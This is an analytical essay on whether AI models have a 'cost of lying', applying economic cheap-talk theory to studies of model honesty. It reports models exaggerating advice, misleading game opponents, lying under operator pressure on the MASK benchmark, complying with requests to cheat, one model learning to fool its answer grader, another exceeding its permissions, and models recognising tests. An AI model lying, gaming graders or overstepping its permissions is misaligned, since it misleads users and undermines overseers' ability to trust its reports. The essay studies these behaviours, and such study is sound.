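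The models might have been so informative because they didn't know how to be strategically vague. To test this, the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 per cent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never named one. No model used the equilibrium intervals without this hint.

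The reasoning models may have recalled the standard formula for the intervals instead of working it out, since it probably appears in their training data. In a further test, the researchers asked the models for two more intervals than the bias allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and gave the true equilibrium intervals in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2 per cent and mostly followed the impossible instruction, so its earlier success doesn't show that it understood the equilibrium.

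### A mistaken reading and an unprofitable strategy

Hasani Balyani and colleagues at first got some of these results badly wrong. Their program estimated what a receiver would learn from each message by taking the first number in it. This worked for bare numbers, but after the hint a model might write "Interval 7", which the program read as 7, or "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", which it read as 0.51. The program then put both numbers on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the seven equilibrium intervals to six decimal places in 80 per cent of its messages, but the program counted only two intervals and estimated that the messages carried less than a third of their actual information.

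Nothing inside the program revealed the error. The researchers corrected it and added a direct count of how many messages named a correct interval, which doesn't require estimating how a receiver would read the messages. The error didn't affect the finding that models report ω + b, because those messages were bare numbers.

They also point out that vagueness would not have helped the models in their experiment. The equilibrium strategy is a best response only to a receiver who expects it, and this receiver was a statistical procedure that learned how a model's messages related to the true states. It could therefore undo any constant exaggeration and buy exactly ω. With this receiver and b = 0.12, a model loses 0.0144 if it reveals everything and 0.0496 if it uses the two equilibrium intervals. When the researchers gave models the hint, the models' losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model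 and bias.

So the experiment doesn't show that the models gave up anything to be informative. Their openness could count as evidence of a lying cost only if they faced a receiver against whom being vague would have earned them a higher payoff.

### Three explanations for the same number

The size of the exaggeration might seem to reveal k. In Kartik's model, an adviser facing an informed receiver exaggerates by b/k over most of the scale, so an exaggeration of exactly b implies that k is 1. That would be a lying cost several times the 0.15 to 0.23 that de Haan and colleagues estimated for people.

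But, like the level-1 adviser, an AI that doesn't mind lying would send the same number if it expected the receiver to believe it. The data therefore fit both an AI that is much more averse to lying than people are and one that isn't averse to it at all.

A third possibility is that the model isn't making a claim about ω. According to the prompts, the receiver would choose an action after reading the message, so "0.62" could mean "buy 62 terabytes" as easily as "you need 62 terabytes". Such a recommendation would be self-serving but not a lie in Sobel's sense. The results from the honesty prompt make this more plausible. At b = 0.01, even if every message without the bias came from that prompt, over 98 per cent of the messages sent under it included the bias. A model that was averse to lying and had just read that honesty was important would be unlikely to misstate the need so consistently.

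Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the model how the receiver will respond and making it complete the sentence "The true need is …". The predictions below are for a true need of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12.

| The receiver | AI with no lying cost | AI with k = 1 | AI that always adds its bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| believes the number | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| subtracts 0.12 from it | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
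| ignores it | any number | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first two entries for k = 1 use the same calculation as for a firm that misjudges k. If the receiver subtracts d, the AI exaggerates by (b + d)/(1 + k).

The same experiment could test whether the cost of lying still restrains the AI when its incentive to lie is stronger. Suppose the receiver believes the number, and the researchers multiply the AI's loss from the purchase by four and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. For an AI with k = 1, the cost of lying is now only a quarter as large relative to the loss from the purchase, so its claim should rise from 0.56 to about 0.60. An AI that refused to lie however strong the incentive would keep saying "0.50".

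### Misleading an opponent

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested whether 18 models, from GPT-3.5 to open reasoning models such as gpt-oss-120b, would mislead another player without being told to. Each model privately chose A or B, then wrote a message to the other player, who would choose next. They counted a message as a misrepresentation if it named the option the model had not chosen. They ran each condition 144 times per model.

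In the main condition, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a false message could help the model if the other player believed it. In the comparison conditions, a false message had less to offer:

| Compared with the main condition | Models that misrepresented significantly less often |
|---|---|
| Every outcome paid zero | 11 of 18 |
| Both players could get their best outcome together | 4 of 18 |
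| The other player had already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt added "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 8 of 18 |

Every model misrepresented its choice in at least some conditions. When the other player had already chosen, the message couldn't change anything, so this condition is close to the last row of the previous table. A model with no lying cost would have no reason to prefer the truth there. Eleven models told the truth more often in this condition, which fits at least a small lying cost. It also fits a simple habit of describing what one has just done, which a model drops when lying offers an advantage.

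Even in the main condition, the highest rate of misrepresentation was about 50 per cent. When half of a player's messages are false, they carry no information, as theory predicts for players with fully opposed interests. Models with lower rates therefore gave their opponents more information than theory predicts, much as human subjects do.

Models that scored higher on separate reasoning tests tended to adjust their misrepresentation more to the situation, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.59 in the comparisons that Taylor and Bergen highlight. In the main condition, the reasoning versions of two models also misrepresented their choices substantially more than the versions without extended reasoning. These are only correlations, and the models also differed in other ways. Still, we would expect these results if some of the honesty came from models failing to notice that a lie would benefit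 them, as in the level-k explanation of human behaviour. That kind of honesty would decline as models became more capable.

Taylor and Bergen assumed that the other player would believe the messages, but the prompt didn't say what that player knew. When they made that player's knowledge more explicit for Llama 3 70B, it misrepresented its choice significantly less often in the main condition. So the measured rate of misrepresentation depends partly on what the model assumes its audience knows, which is another reason to state the receiver's response in any test of k.

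### Lying when the prompt calls for it

Earning points in a game is a rather artificial motive for a model to lie. In practice, the pressure to mislead a user is more likely to come from an operator's instructions. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give in to this general kind of pressure.

The researchers first had to separate lies from mistakes. For each of about 1,500 examples, they asked the model about a fact in neutral terms three times, with two further questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. They then gave the model a prompt in which honesty conflicted with another goal, such as defending an organisation in a press statement. They counted the model's statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, whether or not the belief was correct.

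Of the ten models listed, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 45 per cent. Most models also evaded some questions, so a low rate of lying didn't always mean a high rate of honest answers. When the researchers later removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its statements, its account of whether it had lied matched their classification 84 per cent of the time.

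These figures are from early 2025 and don't describe current models, but some of the patterns may last longer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more facts but lied more often. Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty probably depends more on design decisions and later training than on capability. They also asked models about their preferences over outcomes such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models that placed a higher value on the honest actions lied less on the benchmark. A lying cost would produce this pattern, but the researchers didn't vary how much a model gained by lying, so they can't say how large k is.

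One group of the benchmark's examples is especially close to the case of a dishonest operator. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these examples give the model certain facts privately in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and encourage it to tell the user something false. The benchmark counts only explicit falsehoods, so misleading the user with true statements or omissions would not lower a model's score.

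### Cheating on someone else's behalf

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared models and people on the die-roll task, in which a higher report earns more money. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report the results for them. Some asked for honest reports, and others asked the agent to claim the maximum every time. The researchers gave these instructions to language models and to 975 people, whom they paid to comply.

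People and AI models both overwhelmingly obeyed requests for honesty. But when the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the people refused and reported honestly, even though it cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax report, where every unreported dollar reduced a donation to the Red Cross. The models cheated less than before, but on average they still complied with about 60 per cent of the requests for full cheating. People complied with 25 to 40 per cent across the two tasks.

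Reminders reduced cheating, but how much depended on the model, the wording and the placement. Köbis and colleagues told the models either that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or that they were not permitted to misreport rolls under any circumstances. Each reminder appeared either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in all six cases. The three newer models mostly stopped only when the explicit prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions.

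People in these experiments seem to have had a cost of lying that their pay didn't always outweigh. If the models had one, a plain request usually outweighed it. The task differs from giving advice because the model was lying for the person who instructed it, not to that person. But an operator who wants a shopping assistant to mislead customers is in the same position as the people who wrote these instructions, and the customer is in the position of the Red Cross.

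The effect of the reminders also raises a difficulty for the theory, because Kartik treats k as a fixed feature of the adviser, while whoever writes the prompt can change how honestly these models behave. An ordinary user usually can't see the operator's part of the prompt. She would need to know the model's cost of lying under those instructions, which may be very different from its cost in a published test.

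### Where a lying cost could come from

If an AI has a lying cost, it presumably acquired it in training. The simplest way to create one would be to penalise false statements. Suppose graders detect a false statement with probability v and deduct F from the model's reward when they do. Each false statement then lowers the reward by vF on average, so a penalty of 5 that graders apply half the time resembles a lying cost of 2.5. That would be more than enough to keep an AI honest in the recommendation game at g = 2.

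But v varies from one statement to another. If graders detect only one in a hundred false statements about some subject, the average penalty there is 0.05. An AI that learned the pattern of penalties exactly would be honest about what graders could check and free to lie about the rest. The user most needs honesty on matters that are hard to check, and this kind of training would help her there only if the model generalised from the lies that graders caught to an aversion to false statements in general. In MixTalk, three of five models made larger false claims about attributes that nobody could check, which is a reason not to assume that models will generalise in this way.

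Training can also work against honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) acknowledges that some training data reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, and that models can become too agreeable when training gives too much weight to users' preferences. Such training gives a model an incentive to say false things, even if nobody intended it.

Some developers also write down what they mean by honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. According to the summary, Anthropic assesses whether the model asserts only what it believes, expresses appropriate uncertainty and avoids creating false impressions. The last requirement is broader than a cost of lying, because it also covers true statements that mislead. The summary adds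 that Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. A written rule shows users what the developer is aiming for, but the model's behaviour depends on whether training has made it follow the rule.

### Rewards for admitting misconduct

OpenAI has tried a different approach called *confessions*. After the model answers, it receives a further instruction to report whether its answer followed all of its instructions and where it was unsure. A separate grader rewards the report for honesty alone. The report doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing what it gained.

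In terms of the theory, this removes the model's bias in the report but not in the answer. A sender with no stake in what the receiver believes has no reason to mislead her, so even cheap talk can be credible. The report can therefore be credible without a large lying cost.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. If those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, the share of violations that went unreported was higher, for example 8.8 per cent if the model misbehaved half the time. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, for instance about an ambiguous instruction.

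In a second experiment, the graders of the model's answers and confessions were equally easy to fool. The model learned to fool the answer grader, and the true quality of its answers fell. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations.

OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account is usually easier to produce than an invented one that will satisfy a grader, so the effort of inventing a story is a kind of lying cost. This is plausible for the model OpenAI tested, but it is a reason to worry about later models, because that effort should fall as models get better at inventing stories. A forum commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* makes a similar objection. The commenter accepts that the training can help while models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with, but doubts that this will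 last. A model that could predict this well might report that nothing was wrong, and checking that report would be as hard as checking the original answer.

The separation of rewards could also fail in practice. If a developer retrains or withdraws a model because of what it confesses, confessing has consequences, and a model whose behaviour took them into account would have a reason to conceal its violations. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to detect bad behaviour, not prevent it, and describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

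### Models that recognise a test

All of this evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Developers look for this by checking whether a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in an evaluation. The rate they measure may be too low, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, Opus 4.8 mentioned this possibility more often than its recent predecessors, although another of the company's measures suggested the opposite. Anthropic still judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low.

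OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, its most aligned model. As part of the evidence, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, argues that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of the published tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and to ask readers to consider the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

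Exceeding permission isn't lying, so Astra's score doesn't measure k. But the same caution applies to tests of honesty, because a cost of lying that developers observe in them might not appear outside them, or might change in the model's next version.

How much a user can learn from a test depends on how likely a dishonest model is to recognise it. Suppose she thinks that half of all models would never lie to her, and that the other half lie unless they recognise that they are being tested. A model then passes ten tests. If a dishonest model had a 50 per cent chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, it would almost never pass all ten, so she can be 99.9 per cent confident that this one is honest. If the chance were 90 per cent, she should be only 74 per cent confident. If the tests were so alike that a dishonest model had a 90 per cent chance of recognising all of them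 and otherwise recognised none, she should be only 53 per cent confident, and ten more tests of the same kind would not change that.

### What a user can find out about k

Asking an AI whether it lies doesn't show whether lying is costly to it, because a model with no lying cost would also claim to have one. Asking it to explain its values doesn't help either, since models with and without a lying cost can give the same explanation.

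A user can do somewhat better by testing the model herself. She can ask it questions she already knows the answers to, using the same product she intends to rely on, so that the operator's hidden instructions also apply to her tests. This would reveal a model that lies about everything in the operator's interest, but not one that lies only when the stakes are high or when the user seems unable to check.

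She only needs to know that k exceeds what the AI could gain by lying. If the AI turned down a lie that would have gained it 5, its lying cost was at least 5 in that situation, and she could trust it when a lie of the same kind would gain it less. The most useful tests therefore offer the model more for lying than it will ever gain in use, since a small reward can't separate a model with a high lying cost from one with a low cost. The Confidence Game at least states what a bluff is worth. In it, a model told to pursue fees bluffed on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. But points or fees in a prompt may not influence a model as much as an operator's instruction does, so the results don't directly give a value of k for deployed systems.

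Developers can run far more tests than a user can, and they know how they trained the model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), for example, covers honesty and evaluation awareness. To estimate k for a particular product, a user would need more specific data on how often the model contradicted its own neutral answers as the reward for lying rose and as the operator's instructions encouraged lying more strongly. She would also need to know how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

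A disclosure also comes from an interested party. A developer gains from calling its model honest whether or not it is, so a general claim of honesty deserves little weight by itself. A specific figure is more credible if others can check it and the developer would suffer for getting it wrong. Admissions against the developer's interest are also more credible. OpenAI, for example, had no obvious commercial reason to report limitations in its system card.

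Outside evaluators have less to gain from a good result, and they can make their work easier to trust. Hasani Balyani and colleagues published all their messages and code, so anyone can recompute their figures or correct their reading of the messages. Ren and colleagues kept 500 of their examples private to see whether models did better on the public ones, which would suggest that developers had trained for the test. An evaluator with access to the operator's actual instructions could go further by testing the product with them in place and repeating the tests after each update. Without that access, an outside test measures the lying cost of a model that may differ slightly from the one advising the user.
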